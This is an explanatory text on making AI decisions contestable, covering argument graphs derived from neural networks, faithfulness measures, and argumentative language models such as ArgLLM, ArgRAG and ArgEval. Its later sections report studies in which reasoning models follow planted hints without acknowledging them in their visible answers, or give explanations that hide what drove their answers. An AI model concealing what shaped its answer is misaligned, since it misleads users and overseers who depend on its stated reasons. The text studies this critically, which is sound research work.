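Only the developers and the police's legal experts can change the rules. They did so when they extended the program to attempted fraud, in which the buyer notices the deception in time and does not pay. This change applied to all later complaints. Police policy requires fraud victims to wait at least five days after the promised delivery date before reporting it, and the experts found it hard to decide whether the same wait should apply to someone who never paid and expects no delivery. Odekerken found that experts without a background in logic had trouble predicting how a new counterargument would affect the rest of the graph. Her team built a display that showed the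 effects of adding or removing a fact, and asked the experts to judge sample cases.

Citizens have no comparable way to question a rule. Someone who thinks five days is too long can ignore the advice and hope the analyst agrees, but the next person in her position will get the same advice.

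## Trained neural networks read as argument graphs

Legal experts wrote the rules of the Dutch fraud program, so someone who doubts its advice can find the rule behind it. A neural network has no written rules. It learns its numbers, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, from examples, so nobody chooses any of them for a reason. Yet the arithmetic inside a simple network is almost the same as that of a quantitative argument graph. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, showed how to rewrite such a network as an argument graph without changing any of its outputs.

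The result covers feed-forward networks, which pass numbers in one direction through layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It maps the total *z* to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−*z*).

### Two inputs and one output

The translation works as follows:

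- Each neuron becomes an argument, and the neuron's output is the argument's strength.
- A connection with a positive weight becomes a support, and one with a negative weight becomes an attack. The graph keeps the weight on the link.
- A bias *b* becomes a base score of 1 / (1 + e^−*b*), so a bias of 0 gives a base score of 0.5.
- An input has no attackers or supporters, so its value is both its base score and its strength.

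Suppose the train-booking agent used a tiny network trained on the woman's past choices. Early arrival has value 0.8 and weight 2, the engineering works have value 0.6 and weight −3, and the output neuron has bias 0.5. The total is 0.5 + 2 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.6 = 0.3, which the logistic function turns into 0.574. The agent books because this is above 0.5.

In the graph, early arrival supports the booking and the engineering works attack it. The booking's base score β is 0.622, and the weighted sum *S* of its supporters and attackers is 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2. Potyka's rule sets the booking's strength to 1 / (1 + ((1 − β) / β) × e^−*S*), which again gives 0.574. The two calculations always agree because (1 − β) / β equals e^−*b*. If the woman shows that early arrival should score only 0.4, both give 0.378 and the agent doesn't book.

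The graph also shows that booking has a base score of 0.622, so this agent favours it before any reasons are counted. In a graph that a person designs, that score would express somebody's initial judgement. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, point out that it cannot mean this in a trained network, whose numbers start out random. There may be nobody who can defend the score if the woman asks about it.

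Potyka checked the rule against 14 properties that researchers want from a quantitative argument graph, for example that adding an attacker never strengthens an argument. The rule satisfies all of them, except that a base score of exactly 0 or 1 can never change. DF-QuAD does worse, since an attacker and a supporter that both have strength 1 cancel out the effect of every other argument. However, the proof for Potyka's rule assumes that every link has a weight of 1 or −1. In the booking network, an attacker and a supporter of equal strength would not cancel out, as one of the properties requires, because the attack has the larger weight.

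### Why the exact graph does not help

The full graph is as faithful as an explanation can be, because computing its strengths is the same calculation as running the network. But Potyka concluded that the translation did not seem immediately helpful for understanding networks, because they are so large and dense. One network in Kim and Lee's experiments takes 30 measurements of a tissue sample as inputs and has 20 hidden layers (the layers between the inputs and the output) of 100 neurons each. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, its graph has more than 190,000 links.

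Besides size, another obstacle is that hidden neurons do not stand for anything a person can dispute, unlike the inputs of the booking network. Calling a hidden neuron an argument does not give it a claim, so no one can object that "neuron 14 in layer 3" is false.

A single input can also count both for and against a decision. Suppose the woman dislikes arriving late but also dislikes waiting for hours. A network could learn this with two hidden neurons, one that supports the booking and becomes active when the train arrives reasonably early, and another that attacks the booking and becomes active only when the train arrives far too early. Early arrival supports both neurons, so the signs on the links don't show whether it helps or harms the booking. That depends on how early the train arrives.

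### Merging similar neurons

*SpArX* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2023) shrinks the network before translating it into a graph, to make the graph readable. It groups hidden neurons in the same layer that give similar outputs across many examples, then merges each group into one neuron. The merged neuron takes the average of the group's biases and incoming weights and the sum of its outgoing weights.

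Suppose two hidden neurons output 0.6 and 0.8 for a train, and their connections to the booking have weights of 1 and 2. Together they contribute 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. After merging, a single neuron outputs about 0.7 with a weight of 3 and contributes 2.1. If the booking has a bias of −2.15, the original network outputs 0.512 and books the train, while the merged network outputs 0.488 and doesn't book it.

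SpArX has two measures of how much the merged network differs from the original, both of which are 0 for a perfect match. Input-output unfaithfulness is the sum of the squared differences between the two networks' outputs over a set of examples. In the booking example it is about 0.0006. Structural unfaithfulness is the same sum for the hidden neurons, comparing each original neuron with the merged one that replaced it. In the booking example it is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Either measure can cover the whole data set or give more weight to examples that resemble the case a person is asking about.

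*SpArX* includes the structural measure because it argues that an explanation can agree with a network's inputs and outputs and still misdescribe its mechanics. This is an advance on methods that compare only outputs. But the booking example shows that a graph with two low scores can still reach a different decision from the network about an individual, because a tiny difference in output can reverse a decision that was close to the threshold. Anyone who uses a shrunken graph to explain a decision should at least check that it gives the same decision as the network.

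SpArX groups the neurons in every layer by their behaviour in the original network, so errors from one layer carry over into the next. In 2025, Kim and Lee improved the method by shrinking one layer and recalculating the outputs before grouping the neurons in the next. They compared the two methods on data about 569 breast tumours, using networks with 5, 10 and 20 hidden layers, and theirs had lower input-output and structural unfaithfulness every time. With 20 layers of 100 neurons, input-output unfaithfulness fell by about a fifth, from 0.0131 to 0.0104, and structural unfaithfulness fell by 6%, from 0.4342 to 0.4084.

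Even a heavily shrunken graph can be hard to follow. Kim and Lee measure its complexity by multiplying the numbers of merged neurons in the hidden layers, which gives the number of routes through those layers. With 20 hidden layers, keeping only two merged neurons in each still leaves over a million routes. Shrinking therefore looks most promising for networks with one or two hidden layers.

### What disappears from the smaller graph

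A person who reads the smaller graph will want to know whether its most important reasons are also the network's. Peacock, Mansi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, tested this on four data sets: iris flowers, diabetes, breast cancer, and COMPAS, which concerns the risk that defendants will reoffend. They scored every argument by how strongly it influences the output, and did the same for every link. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring items were still in the top ten after shrinking:

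| Data set | Top arguments kept, 20% shrinkage | Top arguments kept, 80% shrinkage | Top links kept, 20% shrinkage | Top links kept, 80% shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 58% | 73% | 28% | 39% |
| Diabetes | 82% | 59% | 25% | 49% |
| Cancer | 78% | 60% | 27% | 28% |
| COMPAS | 88% | 60% | 31% | 62% |

Peacock and colleagues conclude that shrinking preserves the importance of arguments well but not that of links. This is worrying for anyone who wants to contest a decision, because a person who accepts that a fact is true but denies that it is relevant is disputing a link. In most rows, the smaller graph misidentifies more than half of the most important links.

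This comparison is imperfect because the networks used for links had at most ten neurons per hidden layer, while those used for arguments had up to 100, and the two kinds of score came from different methods. Some of the percentages also rise as the network shrinks, probably because a very small graph has so few items left that they can easily stay in the top ten, rather than because it preserves more information.

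A more drastic way to get a small graph is to ignore the inside of the network altogether. *MARLeME* (2020), by Kazhdan, Shams and Liò, is a software library for extracting simpler models from groups of agents that have learned by trial and error. It can fit a model to trained game-playing agents in which arguments support the moves the agents make. The usual test of such a model is fidelity, the share of situations in which its output matches the agent's action. Even a model with high fidelity explains the agent only approximately, and defeating one of its arguments does not change the agent.

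Potyka suggested working in the opposite direction. A designer could start with a small graph whose arguments people understand, translate it into a small network, and use ordinary training methods to learn the graph's base scores and weights from data. The graph would make the decisions itself, so nobody would have to shrink it. However, the designer would have to find suitable arguments in advance, and a network with so few connections may predict less well.

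### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

SpArX's two measures are a small sample of the tests in use, which often contradict one another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines eight tests for explanations that either score the inputs by importance or pick out a few as the reasons. It finds that all eight work by changing the input, observing how the model's score responds, and checking whether the response is consistent with the explanation.

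The tests are based on different interpretations of what an explanation means. Two check whether importance scores predict or track changes in the model's score. Three check whether removing or altering the inputs in the explanation changes the model's score. The other three check whether the model's score stays high when only those inputs remain, or stays the same when the other inputs change. The tests also differ in which altered inputs they use and how they combine the results.

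These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose the booking agent has three reasons: the train arrives early, the ticket is cheap, and the ticket is refundable. A cheap ticket only matters to the agent if it is refundable. One explanation names early arrival as the reason for the booking and another names the cheap ticket. The agent's scores are:

| Reasons available to the agent | Score |
|---|---|
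| All three | 0.9 |
| Early arrival only | 0.6 |
| Cheap ticket only | 0.3 |
| All except early arrival | 0.8 |
| All except the cheap ticket | 0.6 |

The sufficiency test keeps only the named reason. Early arrival does better on this test, with a score of 0.6 compared with 0.3 for the cheap ticket. The comprehensiveness test deletes the named reason and measures how much the score drops. The cheap ticket does better on this one, because deleting it lowers the score by 0.3, while deleting early arrival lowers it by only 0.1.

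Neither test is wrong. "Early arrival was the reason" is the better answer if "the reason" means the one that would best support the decision on its own, but the worse answer if it means the one the decision depended on. The right meaning depends on what the explanation is for. For a woman deciding which reason to challenge, comprehensiveness seems the better guide, since it measures how much the agent's score would fall if she refuted that reason.

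All eight tests use only the model's scores, and the analysis does not cover argument graphs. SpArX's structural measure compares the internal workings of two networks, so it applies a different standard for what an explanation must get right. A graph could do well on this measure and badly on comprehensiveness, or the reverse. Language models raise a further problem because they can give reasons that had no part in producing their answers.

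### Searching for weights that change the answer

If an argument graph matches a neural network, a person could in principle contest the network's decision with an algorithm that Yin and colleagues designed to find link weights that give an argument a desired strength. The algorithm leaves the base scores and links unchanged. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and a separate label marks each link as an attack or a support.

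They guide the search with a number for each link, called a gradient-based relation attribution. It measures how fast the argument's strength changes as the link's weight increases, which is the derivative of strength with respect to weight. A positive number means that a heavier link would strengthen the argument, and a large one means that even a small adjustment to the weight matters.

The algorithm repeats four steps:

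1. Increase one weight by 0.00001, recompute the argument's strength, and divide the change in strength by 0.00001. Restore the weight and do the same for every other link.
2. Move every weight in the direction that brings the strength closer to the target, by its attribution multiplied by a step size.
3. Set any weight that has gone below 0 or above 1 back to the limit.
4. Recompute the strength, and stop if it is within 0.01 of the target or after 1,000 rounds.

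Take the booking with a base score of 0.5. Early arrival, at 0.8, supports it with a weight of 1, and the engineering works, at 0.6, attack it with a weight of 0.5. Under Potyka's rule the booking has a strength of 0.622. The woman wants 0.45, so that the agent won't book. The attributions are 0.188 for early arrival and −0.141 for the engineering works. With a step size of 1, the search takes three rounds:

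| Round | Weight of early arrival | Weight of engineering works | Strength of booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.622 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.505 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.443 |

Changing the weights cannot give an argument every target strength. Yin and colleagues prove that the attainable strengths form an unbroken range, and show how to find its ends. The argument is strongest when every support in the graph has a weight of 1 and every attack has a weight of 0. It is weakest when the attacks on it have a weight of 1, the supports for it have a weight of 0, and the other weights in the graph make its attackers as strong as possible.

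The paper's own illustration seems to break this limit. A film has a strength of 0.827, and a viewer would prefer 0.3. Two arguments support the film, acting at 0.168 and themes at 0.125, and one attacks it, writing at 0.02. On these figures, removing both supports and giving the attack full weight would still leave the film at about 0.78. The rating comes almost entirely from the film's base score. If that score comes from reviews, as it may in such a system, the viewer would do better to dispute the reviews than the importance of acting.

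### Success on random graphs

Yin and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated graphs. One set imitated recommender systems and contained 100 graphs of each size. These graphs had 10 to 100 arguments and about as many links as arguments. The other set imitated neural networks with up to three hidden layers, and its largest graph had 65 arguments and 904 links. The target strength was always halfway between the lowest and highest attainable strengths.

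The algorithm reached the target every time. It sometimes had to restart from different weights, but never needed more than four attempts. The average time was under 1.5 seconds for the recommender graphs and reached 12.5 seconds for the densest networks.

The search reached every attainable target, which shows that it works, but the test was fairly easy. A target in the middle of the range is probably easier to reach than one near its end. Under the published settings, about 13% of the recommender graphs would also have nothing attached to the argument in question. That argument's strength can only equal its base score, so the target would already be met before the search began, unless the researchers removed such cases.

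The theory is also weaker for deep networks. If a link can influence the final argument by only one route, its attribution keeps the same sign whatever its weight, so a person can rely on a finding that more weight on that link helps. Yin and colleagues give no such guarantee for links with several routes, which make up 768 of the 904 links in the fully connected version of their largest network.

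They left tests on real systems and with users to later work. Peacock and colleagues did part of this by running the search on trained networks. They first ran it on the shrunken graph, then divided each new weight equally among the original links that SpArX had merged, and checked whether the full network reached the target. The full network reached it in only 2% to 21% of cases, depending on the data set and the amount of shrinkage, but the strength moved closer to the target in about 80% to over 99% of cases.

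This is a serious problem for contestability, because a person can read the small graph, but a change that would reverse the decision there usually fails to reach its target in the network that makes the decision. Some of the failures may come from how Peacock and colleagues divided the weights. They split every weight equally among the merged links, but SpArX averages a merged neuron's incoming weights, and undoing an average should leave each link with the full weight. They also suspect that the equal split was wrong.

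The transferred weights were more useful as a starting point for a second search on the full network. For networks with at least 500 links, shrinking the network by 90% cut the average running time by 43% to 87%. With little shrinkage, the extra step could take more time than it saved, and in one case on the diabetes data it tripled the running time.

### Reversing a decision without a reason

The search starts from the outcome somebody wants. The woman can use it to find out how to stop the booking, but not whether the booking was wrong. Someone who wanted the opposite outcome could use the same algorithm and get an equally good answer.

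The weights the algorithm finds are also only one of many solutions. In the booking example, it lowered the weight of early arrival and raised that of the engineering works. Cutting the weight of early arrival to about 0.12 and leaving the other unchanged would have had the same effect. A person might prefer the first solution because they think delays deserve more attention, or the second because they think arriving early hardly matters. The algorithm chooses between them using the slope of a function, and the woman may hold neither view.

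A film recommender can keep separate weights for each viewer, but a network that judges many people applies the same weights to all of them, so a change made for one person applies to everyone. The change can also be large. In an example from Peacock and colleagues, the search adjusts a network that classifies irises, replacing connection weights of 12.63 and 11.91 with 0.57 and 0.94. The flower being examined gets the desired score, but nothing in the search protects the answers for other flowers. Yin and colleagues propose a version that would look for the right strengths in several cases at once. This would be a clear improvement, though somebody would still have to decide which strengths are right.

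A more faithful graph would not solve this either. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that scientists can't conclude that the world works as their model does, however accurate the model and however faithful the explanation of it, because a model can predict outcomes without sharing the structure that produces them. Evidence about that structure has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments or established theory. Something similar holds for contested decisions. A faithful graph can show that the network gives early arrival a weight of 2, but whether early arrival deserves that weight depends on the woman's interests.

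The method is still useful once somebody has a reason to change a weight. If the woman can show that the agent underrates delays, she could hold the weight of early arrival fixed and calculate how far the weight of the engineering works would have to rise. In the example, even the maximum weight of 1 leaves the booking at 0.55, so she would learn that this objection alone cannot overturn it. Someone reviewing the system could likewise reject a reversal that required an absurd weight.

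If one of the inputs is false, she has a simpler option, which is to correct it and run the network again. This requires no search or shrunken graph and doesn't affect anyone else's decision. Trained networks handle this kind of challenge best, and it hardly needs the graph. The graph would matter for objections to the network's reasoning, but the exact version is too large to read and the readable version often points to the wrong links.

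## Language models that argue before they answer

A language model can write its arguments out in sentences, which people can dispute, unlike the activity of a hidden neuron. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability to build argumentative language models, or ArgLLMs. The language model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores each one. The DF-QuAD formula, rather than the model, then computes whether the claim counts as true.

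### One claim in three steps

Their opening example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The language model Mixtral called the claim false when they asked it directly, and again when they asked it to reason step by step. An ArgLLM built on the same model called it true, in three steps:

1. **Writing.** One prompt asks for a short argument supporting the claim, and another asks for one attacking it. Mixtral's supporting argument starts from the fact that Kepler's works were once controversial. The attacking argument points to the lack of precise historical records.
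2. **Scoring.** A further prompt shows the model each argument beside the claim and asks how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that the argument makes a compelling case. The supporting argument gets 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70.
3. **Calculating.** These numbers become base scores. Support exceeds attack by 0.15, so a claim that starts at a neutral 0.5 ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. Anything above 0.5 counts as true.

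The published result is 0.75, not 0.575. This implies that the claim started at about 0.71, since 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.15 is roughly 0.75. In one version of the system, the model also scores the claim before the formula counts any arguments. A claim that starts at 0.71 would have counted as true without either argument.

If the claim starts at 0.5 and has one argument on each side, the formula labels it true if the supporting argument has the higher score and false otherwise, including when the scores tie. Quadratic energy can contradict DF-QuAD on larger graphs, but the two rules have to agree in this setting, and they gave identical accuracy. A deeper version gives each of the two arguments its own supporter and attacker, which makes seven arguments including the claim.

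### What the arguments add to accuracy

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim needs several steps of inference, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. These are the average accuracies of the seven language models that they tested on all three sets, with one argument on each side:

| Data set | Direct question | Chain of thought | Model's confidence in the claim | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, claim starts at model's confidence |
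|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim | 72.4% | 74.3% | 72.4% | 66.6% | 73.6% |
| StrategyClaim | 66.4% | 67.7% | 65.4% | 59.6% | 66.1% |
| MedClaim | 60.4% | 62.3% | 59.1% | 55.1% | 58.1% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform comparably to chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The last column supports this for the first two data sets, but on MedClaim the ArgLLMs trail by four points.

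The last column also includes the model's own opinion of the claim. Adding the arguments to that opinion raised accuracy by about one point on two data sets and lowered it by one point on the third, compared with the confidence column. When only the arguments counted, accuracy was five to seven points lower than with direct questioning. The gap was wider for GPT-4o, a larger model tested only on MedClaim, which scored 85% when asked directly, 74% on arguments alone, and 83% with both.

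A user therefore has to choose between a more accurate version that starts from a number with no reasons behind it and a less accurate one that rests entirely on reasons. These models are weak by current standards, so the accuracy gap may be different today.

Training can narrow the accuracy gap between arguing first and answering directly. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) keeps the claim's starting score at 0.5, allows any number of arguments on each side, and adds the verdict "uncertain" for claims that end between one third and two thirds. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the untrained system got 58.5% of 750 claims right, against 63.5% for direct questioning. The researchers then trained a separate scorer, adjusting it so that the verdict the formula computes from its scores moves closer to the correct answer. The best scorer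 reached 67.7%, slightly above the 65.9% of the best model trained to answer directly. On a second set of real-world claims, the best direct model was slightly more accurate.

### Four ways to score an argument

With one argument on each side, a small change in either score can reverse the verdict, so the scoring method matters a great deal. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods. The simplest is to ask the model for a number, as in the Kepler example. The others involve having the model produce ten responses and measuring how far they agree in meaning.

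Asking for a number gave the best accuracy, or tied for it, in 25 of 36 combinations of data set, model and settings, and was never significantly worse than the best method. This makes sense, because agreement between responses measures consistency, and a model can repeat a poor argument consistently. In one combination, asking for a number gave 65.6% accuracy and the next best method gave 52.6%. Zhou and colleagues ran each combination once, on fairly small models, so the ranking could change, but that 13-point gap still shows how much an ArgLLM's performance depends on the scores.

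### Changing a score or adding an argument

People can tell a chatbot that it is wrong, but nothing guarantees how it will respond. Freedman and colleagues define two properties that give ArgLLM users more assurance. They call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, including none, and "con" if the number is odd. An argument that attacks one of the claim's attackers is therefore pro.

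- **Base score contestability:** raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never increases it.
- **Argument relation contestability:** adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

They prove that DF-QuAD has both properties when the graph is a tree, as it always is in an ArgLLM. The properties guarantee that a challenge won't backfire, but not that it will have any effect. If one supporter already has strength 1, for example, the supporting force is at its maximum and another supporter adds nothing. Quadratic energy satisfies stricter versions, under which every such change moves the result unless a score is stuck at 0 or 1.

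*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) puts these challenges on a public website. Its example question is whether Ukraine will join the European Union before 2030. The site shows each argument in a box with its score, and joins the boxes with green links for support and red links for attack. A user who thinks an argument is overrated can lower its score with a slider. She can also add a supporting or attacking argument with a button, or type information into a chat window for the language model to turn into one. The site recomputes the verdict after each change. Users can also upload documents for the model to draw on when it writes its arguments.

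Suppose a user objects that Kepler's works could be controversial without being banned. She might lower the supporting argument from 0.85 to 0.60, or leave it alone and add her objection as an attack on it with a score of 0.5. The attack cuts the supporting argument's strength to 0.425. The effect on the verdict depends on where the claim started:

| Challenge | Claim starts at 0.5 | Claim starts at 0.71 |
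|---|---|---|
| None | 0.575, true | 0.75, true |
| Lower the supporting argument to 0.60 | 0.45, false | 0.64, true |
| Add the objection as an attack | 0.36, false | 0.51, true |

In the right-hand column, she makes a reasonable objection to the only supporting argument and still loses. She loses because of the model's initial confidence in the claim, which comes with no argument for her to rebut.

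Users can move a slider without giving a reason, but adding an argument with the button puts their reason in the graph, where someone else can attack it. The slider also combines two objections, because the model is prompted to give a single score for both an argument's truth and how well it supports or refutes the claim. A user who accepts that Kepler's works were controversial but thinks this is irrelevant has to lower the same score as a user who thinks it is false.

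It is unclear how well people would use these controls. The site lets the model write up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument, to a depth of two, so a graph could have 73 boxes. Dejl and colleagues describe the software but report no tests with users. Vasileiou and colleagues list the questions such tests should answer, including whether people can find mistakes easily and whether checking the arguments takes longer than doing the work alone.

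### Arguments from retrieved documents

An ArgLLM's arguments come from the model's memory, so a user may have no way to check them. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) takes its arguments from documents instead. It searches a collection for passages about the claim and treats each passage as an argument. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and then labels the relations between the passages. Every argument starts with a strength of 0.5, and the program computes the result using quadratic energy.

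The example claim is that coffee improves cognitive performance. The program retrieves five passages and discards two as irrelevant, one about dementia and one about antioxidants. Of the remaining three, two support the claim and one contradicts it, and the claim's final score is 0.67. A user who has looked at the underlying studies might trust one supporting passage less and the contradicting one more. If she changes their base scores to 0.1 and 0.9, the claim's score falls to 0.46, which counts as false. She can also correct a wrong label, such as a supporting passage marked as contradicting the claim.

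With GPT-4.1-mini and ten passages per claim, the program judged 89.8% of public health claims correctly. The same model scored 83.8% with no documents, and only 67.0% when it read the passages and answered in the usual way. For claims by US presidential candidates, with evidence from Reddit, the corresponding figures were 80.4%, 72.5% and 71.6%. Contradictory or irrelevant passages seem to lower a model's accuracy when it reads them all at once, and sorting them first helps.

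Two features limit what a user can challenge. The program drops the passages that the model labels irrelevant, so a wrongly discarded passage is missing from the graph. If the model labels all of them irrelevant, the program prompts the model directly for an answer, and that verdict has no argument graph.

### What "faithful by construction" covers

Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, describe the explanations from ArgLLMs, ArgRAG and their own later system as "faithful by construction". This is correct for the last step. The explanation of that step is intrinsic because a fixed formula computes the verdict from the arguments, links and scores, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

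The guarantee is narrow, though. In one of the combinations that Zhou and colleagues tested, a scoring method produced verdicts that all followed faithfully from their scores but were right only 46.4% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Freedman and colleagues compare the argument graph to the rules of a decision tree, which also explain the output they produce. But a decision tree's rules usually apply to facts about a case, such as a patient's age, while the formula in an ArgLLM applies to numbers from an opaque model. The graph doesn't show why Mixtral gave the supporting argument 0.85 and not 0.65. The 2026 work on training also calls its explanations faithful by construction, but its abstract specifies that the verdict is faithful to the arguments and scores that determine it.

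That work also contains evidence that a score may not measure what its name suggests. One test measured how well each scorer ranked arguments of declining quality, with 1 meaning perfect agreement with the correct order. The untrained model reached 0.878, while the trained scorer with the most accurate verdicts reached only 0.709. Extra training on ranking and consistency raised the trained scorer's result to 0.921, but its accuracy fell from 67.7% to 58.4% on the main set of claims and hardly changed on the real-world claims.

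So on the main set, the scores that gave the best verdicts were not the ones that best reflected the quality of the arguments, possibly because the scorer is given the claim as well as the argument. It could learn to predict whether the claim is true and then score the arguments to match. The verdict would still follow from the scores, but the graph would not show the prediction that determined them.

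### Testing whether the answer came first

The same thing could happen without any training. ArgLLMs use separate prompts for writing and scoring, so the model never sees a verdict of its own. But the same model responds to every prompt, so a leaning towards "true" could affect each response. The model could write a better argument for one side or score that side more generously. The writing prompt also allows the model to reply that it has no valid argument, which can leave one side without an argument.

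To detect this, researchers could collect strong and weak arguments on both sides of many claims, written by people or by a different model, and ask the model under test to score them. They would also ask it directly whether each claim is true. If it regularly scored weak arguments for its own answer above strong arguments against that answer, the scores would be following the answer.

A more invasive test would use a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the final verdict from the model's internal activity before the model has written any arguments. If the probe succeeded, it would show that the verdict was available early, but not that it shaped the arguments, since internal activity can contain information that the model doesn't use. Researchers would also have to alter that activity and see whether the arguments and scores changed.

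For ordinary chains of thought, *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) mentions a less demanding test called early answering, which has the model answer before its reasoning is complete. The accuracy results for ArgLLMs allow a rough version of this test. The model's confidence in a claim before any arguments was about as accurate as the verdict that combined it with arguments. This suggests that the arguments seldom improved on the initial verdict, although the two verdicts may have differed on individual claims.

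In one comparison from the work on training, the researchers gave every argument the same score of 0.5, so that only the number of arguments on each side could matter. The untrained system still got 55.5% of the claims right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common answers. Much of the answer was therefore present in how many arguments the model wrote for each side, before it had scored any of them. One would expect this from a model that had already settled on an answer, but also from one that listed whatever reasons it could find, because true claims tend to have more reasons in their favour. Distinguishing these explanations would require a test that separates the arguments from the answer.

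*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared how four models judged sources with their step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. The models gave weight to sources that sounded methodical, and responded to impossible statistics almost exactly as they did to valid ones. Reasoning did not cause or correct this flaw. The experiment did not involve argument graphs, but a model with the same flaw would probably give a high base score to an argument containing impossible numbers.

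### Hints that models follow and do not mention

Researchers have studied the chain of thought more thoroughly. In a common experiment, they add a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that a particular answer is right, and check the cases where the hint changes the model's answer. A faithful chain of thought should then mention the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues ran this experiment on reasoning models in 2025, and *Faithful or Fabricated?* reports that the models seldom disclosed the hints, even when the hints had clearly influenced their answers.

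*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. These models first write a long "thinking" text, which users may not see, and then a visible answer. In 55.4% of cases, only the thinking text acknowledged the hint. In 11.8%, neither text did. The visible answer acknowledged it in about a third of cases.

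Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines answers that reached their conclusion by an illogical shortcut. In a separate session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged an illogical step in all 13 of its own confirmed cases, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions. Because it flagged so many questions, the result is only weak evidence that scoring arguments separately, as ArgLLMs do, would catch errors that a model misses while writing.

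### Explanations that help predict the next answer

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reach a more encouraging conclusion. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

In their experiment, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then sees another patient who differs in at most two respects, such as age and blood pressure. It predicts the first model's judgement twice, without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

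(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, or 30%.

Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It chose to stay on course, saying it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

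This result is compatible with the hint experiments, which test something different. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease partly because of the patient's age and partly because a note in the file says that a professor suspects it, but its explanation mentions only age. The explanation will help a predictor with other patients, whose files contain no such note, because age does affect the model's judgements. It will fail the hint test because it omits the note. The hint experiments deliberately collect cases where there is something specific to leave out, while Mayne and colleagues measure an average over ordinary cases and acknowledge that it offers no assurance about the worst ones.

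An explanation can also help with prediction even if it doesn't report how the model reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations removed 30% to 36% of the prediction errors, and the substitutes removed 28% to 33%. The difference was consistent, and they take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own workings. But the substitutes provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit, although they came from a model that had no access to the original model's reasoning.

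The hint experiments matter more to someone contesting a decision. A patient who wants to overturn the diagnosis needs to know about the professor's note, and it helps her little that explanations are informative on average.

An argument graph would not necessarily reveal the note either. Suppose a hint that Kepler's works were banned raises the supporting argument's score from 0.65 to 0.85. Against an attack of 0.70, a claim that starts at 0.5 then ends at 0.575 instead of 0.475, so the verdict changes from false to true. The graph shows the 0.85 and the correct calculation, but not the hint. A user who finds 0.85 too high can still lower it enough to reverse the verdict, without learning where the number came from. Correcting a sentence in a chain of thought is not guaranteed to change the answer, because the sentence may not have influenced it. Lowering the score, though, corrects only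 this claim. The language model is unchanged, and the same hint could mislead it again on the next one.

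## Brain tumour treatment advice: one correction, many cases

ArgEval, the later system by Dejl and colleagues, differs from an ArgLLM in that it writes its arguments once and reuses them for every case. A doctor who corrects the advice for one patient can therefore also change it for others. The researchers tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

### From guidelines to reusable graphs

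ArgEval begins with documents that explain how to make a certain kind of decision, in this case four clinical guidelines published between 2014 and 2025. The researchers picked out the relevant pages, software split them into 67 passages, and a language model found 179 treatments in them. The researchers kept nine specific treatments that at least three guidelines mention, and left out combinations. An oncologist who reviewed the list found that it covered the most common single treatments but also included some less relevant ones.

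For each treatment, the model builds a quantitative argument graph in three steps:

1. It reads the passages about the treatment and writes arguments for and against it. Each argument comes with a condition that describes the patients it applies to.
2. It gives each argument a base score.
3. It turns each condition into a test that a program can check, such as "age at least 65". If the test needs a new fact about the patient, the model adds that property to a list shared by all the graphs, with a description of what it means.

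Some versions guide the first step with three questions that a medical expert helped to write: whether the patient has a contraindication, whether the guidelines show a net benefit, and whether a better treatment rules out the one being considered.

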